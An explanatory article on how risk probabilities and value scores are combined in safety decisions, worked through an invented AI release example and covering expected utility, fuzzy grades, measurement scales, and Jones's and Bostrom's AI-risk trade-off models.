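# Combining risk probabilities with value scores in safety decisions

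## What is being combined, and what do the numbers mean?

Safety decisions usually depend on how likely harm is, which analysts express as a probability, and how good, useful or acceptable each option would be, which people express as a grade, rating or score. Engineers, doctors, regulators and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) all have to combine the two before they can choose. Many of them use an *aggregation rule*, a formula that turns several numbers into one. Different rules can pick different options from the same figures, and each rule makes sense only if the numbers mean something fairly specific.

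### An invented release decision

The following case and its figures are invented. A developer has finished an AI system and can release it openly, so that anyone can download and run it (option A), release it only to vetted users (option B), or withhold it (option C). Analysts estimate the probability of a serious incident within a year under each option. A panel then grades each option twice from 0 to 1, once for how acceptable it finds the risk and once for how beneficial it expects the option to be.

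| Option | Yearly probability of a serious incident | Acceptability of the risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open release | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B: vetted users | 0.004 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C: withheld | 0.0005 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

All nine numbers lie between 0 and 1, and a spreadsheet can add or multiply any of them, but they are not all the same kind of number. The incident column holds probabilities, while the benefit column holds *value scores*, which rate how good, useful or acceptable something is rather than how likely it is.

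The acceptability column also holds value scores, not a second set of risk estimates. It records the panel's judgement of the analysts' probabilities, and no simple formula converts those probabilities into the panel's grades. Between A and B, the probability falls by 0.016 and the grade rises by 0.5. Between B and C, the probability falls by 0.0035, less than a quarter as much, but the grade rises by 0.3. The panel has added its own judgement, but its grades also take the probabilities into account, so a formula that uses both columns may count the same risk twice.

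### Probability

Mathematically, a probability is a number that obeys a few rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the standard ones, which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. No probability is negative. The whole set of possible outcomes has probability 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Under option A, exactly one of "an incident this year" and "no incident this year" must happen, so if the first has probability 0.02, the second has probability 0.98.

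These rules do not settle what a probability measures. On one reading it is a frequency: if a bus has come late on 30 of the last 300 mornings, the frequency of lateness is 0.1. On another it is a degree of belief. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* illustrates this with a coin that someone has flipped and slapped against their wrist. The coin already shows heads or tails, so a 50% probability of heads can only describe the person's ignorance, and it amounts to a willingness to bet on heads at even odds. (Philosophers also discuss physical chances, such as that of a radium atom decaying within a year, and the degree to which evidence supports a claim.)

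The 0.02 for option A is probably based on both frequency and judgement. This particular system has not been released enough times to measure how often it causes incidents. The analysts may have started from the frequency among earlier releases that they thought similar, and then adjusted it by judgement, which makes the result a degree of belief. Such estimates can still be tested against experience. If analysts assign 0.02 to a great many events and one in five of them happens, the analysts were wrong. A benefit grade of 0.9 can't be tested this way unless somebody first specifies what would show it to be wrong.

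Numbers can obey Kolmogorov's rules without being probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that mass, length and volume obey them once they are rescaled to total 1. The panel's benefit grades can be rescaled the same way. They add up to 1.6, and dividing each by 1.6 gives about 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06. These numbers sum to 1, like a probability distribution, but they are shares of a total score, and 0.56 is not the chance of any event.

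### Value scores and utilities

A hotel guest's rating of four stars out of five is a value score, not an 80% probability. The guest may be entirely certain about the room, the breakfast and the street noise when giving it.

A *utility* is a much more demanding kind of value number, because a person's choices between gambles determine it. Suppose a diner likes sushi best, then pizza, then toast, and let sushi count as 1 and toast as 0. The diner can have either pizza for certain or a gamble that gives sushi with some probability and toast otherwise. If the diner finds the two equally attractive when the chance of sushi is 0.6, then pizza has a utility of 0.6. Because utilities are built from probabilities, averaging them by probability ranks gambles as the diner does, provided the diner's choices are consistent enough.

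The panel did not go through a procedure like this. Its benefit grades are utilities only if it considers B's benefit exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.625 chance of A's benefit and a 0.375 chance of C's, because 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6. If asked, the panel might agree, or it might just as well say that it wrote 0.6 because B seemed a bit better than middling. In that case, the grade is only a value score.

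### Membership grades

The third kind of number comes from fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965 as a mathematical treatment of vague words. Unlike an ordinary set, which either contains a thing or does not, a fuzzy set has no sharp boundary and can contain a thing to some degree. The *membership grade* expresses that degree as a number from 0 to 1. *Fuzzy set theory*, a textbook chapter from the University of Idaho, gives the example of a cup of coffee that several people might judge to be "hot" to degrees of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.80. They could all read the same thermometer and still differ, because they disagree about how well the word "hot" fits.

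The panel's acceptability column fits this reading because "acceptable risk" is a class with no sharp boundary. The 0.7 would be the degree to which option B belongs to that class.

*Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment* (1970), by Richard Bellman and Zadeh, distinguishes fuzziness from randomness and proposes a rule for fuzzy decisions. They define randomness as uncertainty about whether something belongs to a class with a sharp boundary, and fuzziness as a property of a class that has grades between belonging and not belonging. Their example of a fuzzy constraint is that a cost should not be "substantially higher" than some stated amount. A buyer can know the cost to the cent and still be unsure whether it meets this condition.

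The release decision involves both. Whether a serious incident will happen this year is uncertain in the first sense, provided that the analysts have defined "serious" precisely. If they have not, 0.02 is the probability of a vaguely defined event, and two analysts may report different figures because they have different events in mind.

Membership grades and probabilities also combine differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* explains that the degree of truth of a compound statement such as "Carles is tall and Chris is rich" depends only on the degrees of truth of its two parts. Probabilities lack this property, and the entry's supplementary *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* conclude that degrees of truth therefore cannot be probabilities or degrees of belief. The notes use the example of sunshine at noon tomorrow and rain at midnight. Suppose each has a probability of 0.5.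 Those two figures don't determine the probability of getting both, which is 0.25 if the events are independent, 0.5 if they always occur together and 0 if one rules out the other.

### Equal numbers, different bottles

Two numbers can both range from 0 to 1 and still mean different things. In a well-known example from the editorial *Fuzzy Models*, Bezdek (1993) imagined a traveller who has gone a week in the desert without a drink and finds two bottles, one of which they must drink from. The label on bottle A gives its contents a membership of 0.91 in the class of drinkable liquids, while the label on bottle B gives a probability of 0.91 that its contents are drinkable.

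Bezdek expected most people to take A. A's membership of 0.91 means that its liquid is fairly similar to pure water, so it might be swamp water but would not be acid. B's probability of 0.91 means that in a long run of such bottles about 91% would be drinkable, and the remaining 9% could be deadly. The traveller then opens both bottles and finds beer in A and hydrochloric acid in B. A's membership is still 0.91, because the beer is as drinkable as it was before. B's probability drops from 0.91 to 0, because the traveller now knows that the liquid is acid.

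He then changed both labels to 0.5 and thought many people would switch to B, since an even chance of a proper drink is better than a liquid that is certain to be only half suitable. So a membership grade is not always a safer choice than an equal probability. The better bottle depends on the value on the labels and on how someone defined the membership function (the rule that assigns a grade to each liquid).

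That last dependence weakens the example, because Bezdek himself stressed that a fuzzy class has no unique membership function. For "numbers close to 7" he sketched two, a staircase and a triangle. Either would do, since both give 7 the full grade and give equal grades to numbers equally far above and below it. The traveller can be confident that 0.91 excludes acid only if the person who wrote the label used a function that gives acid a much lower grade. The choices are also only what Bezdek expected readers to make, as he reported no experiment.

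The statisticians Woodall and Davis (1994) objected on different grounds, arguing in *Comments on "Editorial"* that probability can play a role much closer to the one Bezdek gave membership, which weakens the case for a separate fuzzy number. For instance, 0.91 could be the share of people who would call the liquid drinkable after looking at it. Like the membership grade, that number would stay the same after the bottle was opened. But it would be the probability that a random person says "drinkable", which is a different event from the one on bottle B, so the traveller would still be wrong to treat the two labels as interchangeable. The objection concerns whether fuzzy sets are needed and doesn't affect the narrower point that two values of 0.91 can call for different choices.

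### Scales and relabellings

Even among value scores, some numbers carry more information than others. The usual way to classify them comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured, without reaching agreement. In response, Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how much the numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry.

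For example, inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, as Hand (1996) puts it in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement*, so a statement about length should not depend on which of them the speaker uses. Statisticians call a change from one legitimate set of numbers to another an admissible or permissible transformation; we call it "relabelling" here. In the table, *x* is the old number, *x′* is the new one, and *a* is positive.

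| Scale | What carries information | Relabellings it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and differences | New zero and new unit: *x′* = *ax* + *b* | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | New unit only: *x′* = *ax* | Length |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* warns against concluding that an object at 60 °C is twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. But if one temperature difference is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

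Probabilities use a stricter scale than any in the table, because their values can't be relabelled without changing their meaning. Stevens later called such scales "absolute". Writing an annual probability of 0.02 as 2% changes only the notation, but squaring it gives 0.0004, which changes the claim from one incident in 50 years to one in 2,500 years.

Stevens's test also applies to the panel's grades. Squaring the benefit column turns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 into 0.81, 0.36 and 0.01. The order stays the same, but the relative size of the steps changes. The step from C to B is larger than the step from B to A before squaring (0.5 against 0.3) and smaller afterward (0.35 against 0.45). If the panel says that the squared column represents its opinion just as well, its grades are ordinal, and any argument based on the size of the steps uses information the panel did not mean to give.

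Suppose the panel rejects the squared column because it thinks the step from C to B is larger than the step from B to A, and it can compare the sizes of steps in general. Then the scale may be interval. Halving every grade and adding 0.5 gives 0.95, 0.80 and 0.55, which still lie between 0 and 1 and keep the two steps in a ratio of five to three. But A's grade is now about 1.7 times C's, when before it was nine times C's. To defend "nine times as beneficial", the panel would need a true zero, a level at which an option brings no benefit.

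Fixing the ends of the range at 0 and 1 leaves no room for a new zero or unit, but it does not determine the spacing in between. For example, squaring the acceptability grades leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but moves A from 0.2 to 0.04 and B from 0.7 to 0.49.

Without further evidence, it is safest to treat both of the panel's columns as ordinal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that when surveys ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. Stevens thought that most scales psychologists widely used were ordinal, though he added that attempts to build interval scales sometimes succeed. Building one requires a procedure for making the steps equal, which asking people to write down a number between 0 and 1 does not provide.

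Even if the steps within each column were equal, scores in different columns would not be directly comparable. Option B scores 0.7 for acceptability and 0.6 for benefit, but this does not mean that its risk is more acceptable than its benefits are large. Someone would first have to specify which level of acceptability matches which level of benefit.

### The families of rules

People use several kinds of rule to combine such numbers. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight for its importance and adds the results. Expected value has the same form, but it multiplies the value of each possible outcome (a year with an incident, a year without one) by that outcome's probability. A product rule multiplies the scores together. A minimum rule gives each option its lowest score, and a maximum rule gives it its highest. A risk limit excludes every option whose risk is above a stated level,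 whatever its benefits, and leaves the choice among the rest to another rule. Finally, the decision-maker can keep the scores separate instead of producing a single number, perhaps strike out any option that another one matches or beats on every count, and choose among the remainder by judgement.

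## What must value scores be like for expected value to work?

Averaging value scores by probability ranks options as a person would only if the scores are utilities, the numbers that come from the person's own choices between gambles. Suppose an option leads to outcome *x*₁ with probability *p*₁, to *x*₂ with probability *p*₂ and so on up to *xₙ*, and *u* gives the utility of each outcome. The option's expected utility is

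*EU* = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *pₙu*(*xₙ*)

and the rule is to choose the option with the highest total.

One defence of the rule is that people who follow it do better in the long run. This is little help to a developer who releases a particular system once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) also reports that long-run arguments have fallen somewhat out of favour. The other defence starts from conditions on preferences.

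### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if they like X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, they like X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if they rank X above Y and Y above Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to them as Y.
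- Independence: if they prefer X to Y, they still prefer X when someone mixes both with the same chance of the same third thing.

Transitivity has the simplest defence. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a mushroom slice, the diner pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for onion and then mushroom for free. The diner ends up with the original slice and a penny less.

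Completeness is easier to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether a person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. A safety panel faces comparisons that are at least as hard.

Suppose the panel prefers open release without an incident to withholding the system, and prefers withholding it to a serious incident. Continuity then requires the panel to accept some chance of a serious incident, however small, to get the benefit of open release. Someone who would accept no chance at all rejects the axiom and needs a different kind of rule, such as one that puts safety strictly first.

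If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function *u* such that the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form *au* + *b*, with *a* positive, so only the zero and the unit are free, as on any interval scale. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone finds a holiday in Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, whether those two are set at 0 and 1 or at 1 and 5.

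Two people can give identical answers about these holidays even though one loves Cardiff and hates Amsterdam, while the other finds them all mediocre. This is a problem for panels, because averaging the members' utilities assumes that one member's unit is worth the same as another's, and their choices between gambles don't show that it is.

The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, as in a lottery with printed odds. Leonard Savage's 1954 version drops this assumption. It replaces lotteries with acts, whose consequences depend on the true state of the world. For example, a cook who cracks a sixth egg into an omelette gets a larger omelette if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. Savage's main extra condition, the sure-thing principle, is that if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event doesn't happen, the choice between them should depend only on their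 consequences when it does. He derived both a utility function and a single set of probabilities from preferences that meet his axioms. His version is more relevant to a new AI system, which has no record of past releases from which to calculate a frequency.

### How a grade becomes a utility

Both theorems begin with choices and end with numbers, so neither justifies taking a grade that somebody wrote down for another purpose and averaging it. To turn the panel's benefit grades into utilities, an analyst can use a procedure called the standard gamble, which works like this for the three release options:

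1. Set incidents aside for the moment and fix the ends of the scale. The panel likes the benefit of A (open release) best and that of C (withholding) least, so A gets 1 and C gets 0.
2. Offer the panel a choice between B's benefit for certain and a gamble that gives A's benefit with probability *q* and C's otherwise.
3. Raise or lower *q* until the panel is indifferent. That value of *q* is B's utility.
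4. If the old scale is more convenient, stretch the result to fit between C's 0.1 and A's 0.9.

The raw grades pass this test only if the panel stops at the 0.625 worked out earlier. Suppose it stops at 0.8 because it prefers a certain, solid benefit to a sizable risk of getting almost none. B's utility on the old scale is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74, not 0.6.

A score of 6 out of 10 has the same defect, because nobody asked the grader what chance of a 10, with a 0 otherwise, they would accept in place of a certain 6. Even if a careful grader keeps the steps between scores equal, the scores may measure amounts of benefit, and people can care less about each additional unit. The scores would then be an interval scale of benefit, but not of utility.

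A weakness of this procedure is that the panel's answers about imaginary gambles may not match what it would really do. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, reviewed ways of eliciting people's attitudes to risk and concluded that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones.

### What a serious incident costs

Suppose that the panel's original grades do pass the test. The formula still needs a utility for the outcome in which something goes wrong. Let *b* be an option's benefit, *p* its yearly probability of a serious incident, and *L* the loss an incident causes, measured in units of the benefit scale. With probability 1 − *p* the outcome is worth *b*, and with probability *p* it is worth *b* − *L*, so the expected utility is

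(1 − *p*)*b* + *p*(*b* − *L*) = *b* − *pL*

This assumes an incident is equally bad under every option. The acceptability grades are left out because the probabilities already account for the risk.

| Loss *L* | A: 0.9 − 0.02*L* | B: 0.6 − 0.004*L* | C: 0.1 − 0.0005*L* | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.095 | A |
| 50 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.075 | B |
| 200 | −3.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 | C |

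A beats B if its extra benefit of 0.3 exceeds its extra expected loss of 0.016*L*, which is true when *L* is below 18.75. B beats C if its extra benefit of 0.5 exceeds its extra expected loss of 0.0035*L*, which is true when *L* is below about 143. Above that, withholding is best.

Analysts could therefore know all three probabilities exactly and still not know which option to recommend without the loss figure, because probabilities don't measure how bad an incident would be. If B's utility were 0.74 instead of 0.6, the thresholds would move to 10 and about 183, and a panel with an *L* of 15 would switch from open release to vetted users.

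The panel can find *L* with another gamble. It compares C's benefit with no incident to A's benefit with a probability *q* of an incident, and finds the *q* at which it is indifferent. At that point 0.1 = 0.9 − *qL*, so *L* = 0.8/*q*. The panel should release openly if this *q* is above about 4.3%, withhold if it is below 0.56%, and release to vetted users if it is in between.

Many people dislike naming such a figure, particularly when the loss includes lives. Arbital describes an experiment about a hospital administrator who can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on the hospital's other needs. Most subjects were angry that he considered the question at all. But if he wants to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget, his spending has to be consistent with some price per life. If he buys the transplant but refuses a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save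 three people, he could save more lives by reallocating the same money.

A panel that picks B has similarly behaved as if *L* lies between 18.75 and 143, whether or not anyone stated a value. If its next decision implies an *L* of 500 for the same sort of incident, the panel is valuing safety inconsistently. The argument shows only that *L* should be consistent for such incidents, not what it should be.

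### Two calculations about advanced AI

Economists and philosophers have applied the formula to much larger stakes. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asked how long society should run an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of human extinction. He called these risk figures "completely made up" and meant them to illustrate the trade-off.

In Jones's model, people get utility from consumption, and death counts as zero. It is best to keep running the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Ten is the growth rate divided by the extinction risk. Jones estimated that the ratio for Americans today is about six, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average annual consumption is around $40,000. As people get richer, they value a year of life more and extra consumption less, so the gamble eventually stops being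 worthwhile.

When to stop the AI depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones measured it with a parameter γ. At γ = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If running the AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best policy at γ = 1 is to run it for 40 years, which makes survivors 55 times richer but carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. At γ = 2, the best policy is to stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the AI should never run, even at γ = 1.

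A further model treats the danger as a single risk at the moment of adoption and asks for the highest level worth accepting.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle column, infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1% when γ is 2, because with γ above 1, no amount of consumption can raise utility past a ceiling. With Jones's values, his formula gives a utility of 325 for the future without AI and 350 for the future with infinite consumption. The gamble is therefore worth taking only if the chance of survival is above 325/350, or 92.9%. Lower mortality isn't limited by this ceiling, because extra years of life are in the same units as the risk of losing them.

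So the tolerable risk ranges from about 2% to over 90%, and most of that variation comes from the assumptions about value. Jones also pointed out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. Many people think extinction is worse than that, and for them the cutoffs should be lower.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, got much higher figures by counting years of life for only the people alive now. He supposed that they have 40 more years on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, if medicine could hold everyone's mortality at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x*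 below about 97%. If success brought 60 years instead of 1,400, the cutoff would be 33%.

The arithmetic is right, but life-years are a value score, and they are utilities only for someone who would accept any gamble that raises their expected number of years. Bostrom himself observed that few people would take a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them at once, even with a $10,000 bonus. Suppose that in a standard gamble, a person would risk at most a 10% chance of immediate death to get 1,400 years instead of 40. If death has a utility of 0 and 1,400 years has a utility of 1, their utility for 40 years is 0.9. Counting years would put it at 0.03, which would justify accepting up to a 97% chance of death.

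Bostrom's later models allow for some of this. One gives distant years less weight, using a discount rate of 3% a year. In the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, when safety research makes no progress, launching immediately is the best choice at a 95% risk without discounting. With discounting, it is still best at a 20% risk, but at 50% the best choice is never to launch. Bostrom also added curvature, using a parameter of 0.26 from health economics. This parameter applies to quality-adjusted life years, so it is not comparable with Jones's γ, which applies to consumption. Adding curvature has a fairly modest effect on the delays.

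In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The author replied that he would defend the focus on existing people only as one possible part of a better view. The choice of whom to count can change the answer completely. In Jones's model where consumption becomes infinite but mortality does not improve, the tolerable risk falls towards zero as future generations are given more weight.

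### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

The expected value formula counts every probability, however small, so a large enough loss can outweigh everything else. Suppose option B has a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophe that would lose a trillion units. That chance alone subtracts 1,000 units from an option whose benefit is 0.6, so the decision depends on a probability that no analyst can estimate.

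The classic version of the problem is the St. Petersburg game, which dates from 1713. A player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the puzzle disappears if extra dollars bring less and less utility. It comes back if the prizes are in units of utility instead of dollars.

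A common reply is that utility should have limits. If no loss can exceed 10,000 units, a one-in-a-billion chance of it lowers expected value by at most 0.00001 units. But near the limit, a catastrophe that kills ten times as many people can hardly count as worse, which many people find hard to believe. Another proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. This requires choosing a cutoff, and a developer could get a large risk past it by dividing the risk into many small ones.

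The standard gamble gives a more practical check. Scoring the catastrophe as a loss of a trillion units means the panel would refuse to move from C's benefit to A's if the move carried even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the catastrophe. Few panels would stand by that once they saw it written down. The check removes invented numbers, but it won't lower the score if a panel sincerely thinks some outcome is that bad.

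### Attitudes to risk

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two coin-flip bets that both have an expected utility of 4.5. The first wins 10 units or loses 1, and the second wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Maximizing expected utility treats them as equally good, but almost everyone would care which one they had to take.

Utilities can account for some caution. A person who turns down an even chance of $200 or nothing for a certain $90 may get less utility from the second hundred dollars than from the first. But in 1953 the economist Maurice Allais found a pattern of choices that no utilities for money can reproduce. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

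If the utility of nothing is 0, the preference for the certain million means that 0.11*u*($1 million) is greater than 0.10*u*($5 million). The preference for the 10% chance means the opposite. Holding both preferences breaks the independence axiom, because the two choices differ only in whether the 89% chance shared by both options yields $1 million or nothing.

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that such choices can be rational. In her theory, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements, but may give each improvement less weight than its probability. Suppose the weight is the probability squared, and let $1 million have a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. Each popular choice then scores higher than its alternative. The certain million scores 1 and the gamble 0.9901, while the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores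 0.0121.

With the same weights, an incident in the release example counts for almost twice its probability, and the thresholds for *L* fall from 18.75 and 143 to about 9.5 and 72. Doubling *L* would have had nearly the same effect, so it is hard to tell from one such decision whether a panel is especially cautious about risk or thinks incidents are terrible. If *L* came from the panel's answers to gambles, it already includes some of that caution, and applying Buchak's weights as well would count that caution twice.

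Defenders of expected utility have two replies. One is to count the attitude as part of the outcome, so that getting nothing after refusing a certain million is worse than just getting nothing. This makes the formula fit the Allais choices, but if any feature of a gamble can count as part of its outcomes, the formula can fit almost any choice and gives little guidance. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss this approach but don't favour it. The stronger reply concerns sequences of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Peter Hammond (1988) that people who depart from expected utility must either act inconsistently over time or let something other than consequences affect their choices. The two sides disagree about whether the latter is a fault.

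### Unknown probabilities

Sometimes analysts can't settle on one probability. If the panel's *L* is 15, the original estimates give A a score of 0.60, B 0.54 and C about 0.09, so A ranks first. Now suppose the analysts will give only ranges for the probability of an incident: 0.01 to 0.05 for A, 0.002 to 0.01 for B, and 0.0003 to 0.001 for C.

For such cases, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed calculating each option's expected utility under every probability in the set, then choosing the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. The lowest is 0.9 − 0.05 × 15 = 0.15 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.085 for C, so the choice is B. Unlike Savage's axioms, this rule allows for the common dislike of gambles whose odds are unknown.

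The worst-case rule still needs a utility for every outcome, including *L*, and its result depends heavily on where the probability ranges end. A single pessimistic analyst can change the choice by widening one range. Very wide ranges can even lead to a reckless choice. If the analysts know nothing and allow every probability from 0 to 1 for each option, the worst case for every option is a certain incident. The loss is then the same for all of them, so the rule picks open release because it has the largest benefit.

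### Harm compared with a default

Expected utility treats a harm and a missed benefit of the same size alike. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) distinguishes them by adding a default utility, the level a person could ordinarily expect. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative would have led to a better one. The amount of harm is how far the outcome falls below the default or the alternative outcome, whichever is lower.

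Beckers and colleagues discuss a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so their expected utilities are equal if only survival counts, yet doctors systematically favour treatment 1. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. An earlier definition by Richens, Beard and Thompson, which compares each treatment only with no treatment, gives 0% and 10%. Both definitions rate treatment 1 as less harmful, consistent with the doctors' preference, but their scores differ greatly, so a harm score depends on the definition used as well as on the facts.

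Choosing the default is also a value judgement. In the release example, withholding the system harms nobody if the default is a world without it, but it can harm people if they are entitled to expect access.

Beckers and colleagues also warn against simply adding up everyone's expected harm. A policy that is certain to harm one particular person has the same total as one that gives each of *n* people a 1/*n* chance of the same harm, but many people find it much worse to single out a victim. Beckers and colleagues expect people to object more when a thousand victims all come from one poor minority than when chance picks them from the whole population. A single *L* for "a serious incident" does not capture these differences. The panel could assign different losses to incidents that harm different people, but it would then need a separate probability and gamble for each.

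## What can be calculated from scores that only rank?

If a panel never answers questions about gambles, it has only its written grades, which may show only an order from worst to best. Some calculations are still safe with such grades, but the results of others depend on which numbers the panel happened to write down.

### The relabelling test

Measurement theorists call a statement about scores *meaningful* if it stays true, or stays false, under every relabelling that the scale allows. A meaningful statement can be false. Roberts (2009), in *Measurement of Pollution*, gives the example of someone who claims to weigh 1,000 times as much as the Statue of Liberty. The claim is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds. A claim about the ratio of two Celsius temperatures is not meaningful, because converting them to Fahrenheit can change the ratio.

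Averages of ordinal scores often fail this test. Roberts imagines experts who rate the loudness of machines from 1 (quiet) to 5 (extremely loud). One group of machines gets 5, 3 and 1, for an average of 3, and another gets 4, 4 and 2, for an average of 3.33, so the second group seems louder. But if only the order matters, the experts could have numbered the five levels 30, 40, 65, 75 and 100 instead. The averages are then 65 and 63.3, and the first group seems louder. Medians are safer, and in this example the second group has the higher median under both sets of numbers. Roberts concedes that if the steps between the five levels really are equal, the scale isn't ordinal and the example doesn't apply.

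The same thing can happen to the release decision. The table below shows which option each of three rules picks, given the grades for open release (A), vetted users (B) and withholding (C).

| Rule | Original grades | Benefit grades to the fourth power | Both columns relabelled alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.2, 0.6, 0.1: B | 0.2, 0.130, 0.0001: A | 0.5, 0.6, 0.3: B |
| Product | 0.18, 0.42, 0.10: B | 0.131, 0.091, 0.0001: A | 0.475, 0.39, 0.30: A |
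| Sum | 1.1, 1.3, 1.1: B | 0.856, 0.830, 1.0001: C | 1.45, 1.25, 1.30: A |

With the original grades, all three rules pick B. An ordinal scale allows us to raise the benefit grades to the fourth power, which turns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 into about 0.656, 0.130 and 0.0001. With these new grades, none of the rules picks B.

The last column of the table relabels acceptability and benefit in the same way. Every 0.1 becomes 0.3, 0.2 becomes 0.5, 0.7 becomes 0.65 and 0.9 becomes 0.95, while 0.6 and 1 stay the same. Ranking by the minimum still puts B first, and always will, because an increasing function can't change which of two grades is lower. Rankings by the product or the sum can change, and here both switch to A because the gap between 0.2 and 0.6 has shrunk, so A's poor acceptability lowers its score less.

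Some relabellings, applied to both columns, don't change the choice based on the product. For instance, raising both columns to the fourth power raises every product to the fourth power, which keeps the products in the same order. But a conclusion is meaningless if any allowed relabelling changes it.

### Rules for one shared scale

In *On Order Invariant Synthesizing Functions*, Marichal (2002) identified the rules for combining scores that meet three requirements when all the scores share one ordinal scale. Small changes in the scores must never make the result jump, combining several copies of a score must give back that score, and applying the same order-preserving relabelling to all the scores must never change how two results compare. Only minimums, maximums, single inputs, and nested combinations of minimums and maximums qualify. The median of three scores qualifies because it is the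 largest of the three pairwise minimums. Marichal credits Yanovskaya with the first proof, in 1989, for scores that can be any real number, and Ovchinnikov with a closely related result for more general ordered sets.

The main idea of the proof is that the combined grade must be one of the input grades, because relabelling the scale could otherwise change it without changing the inputs. Suppose a rule combined option B's grades of 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.65. A relabelling can leave 0.6 and 0.7 unchanged but move 0.65 to 0.68. The rule must still return 0.65, because B's grades haven't changed, but it must also return 0.68, because that is the new label for 0.65.

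With two columns, this leaves four rules: the minimum, the maximum, acceptability alone and benefit alone. If the two columns must be treated the same way, only the minimum and the maximum remain. The maximum picks C because its risk is fully acceptable, even though its benefit grade is only 0.1. Few panels would want that, so a rule can pass the relabelling test and still be a bad way to choose.

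The condition about jumps matters when the ends of the scale are fixed, as they are for grades from 0 to 1. For example, one rule gives an option a score of 1 if either of its grades is 1, and otherwise gives it the lower grade. This rule passes the test as long as relabellings keep 0 and 1 in place. Under this rule, C ranks first in the release example, but it would rank last if its acceptability were 0.999 instead of 1.

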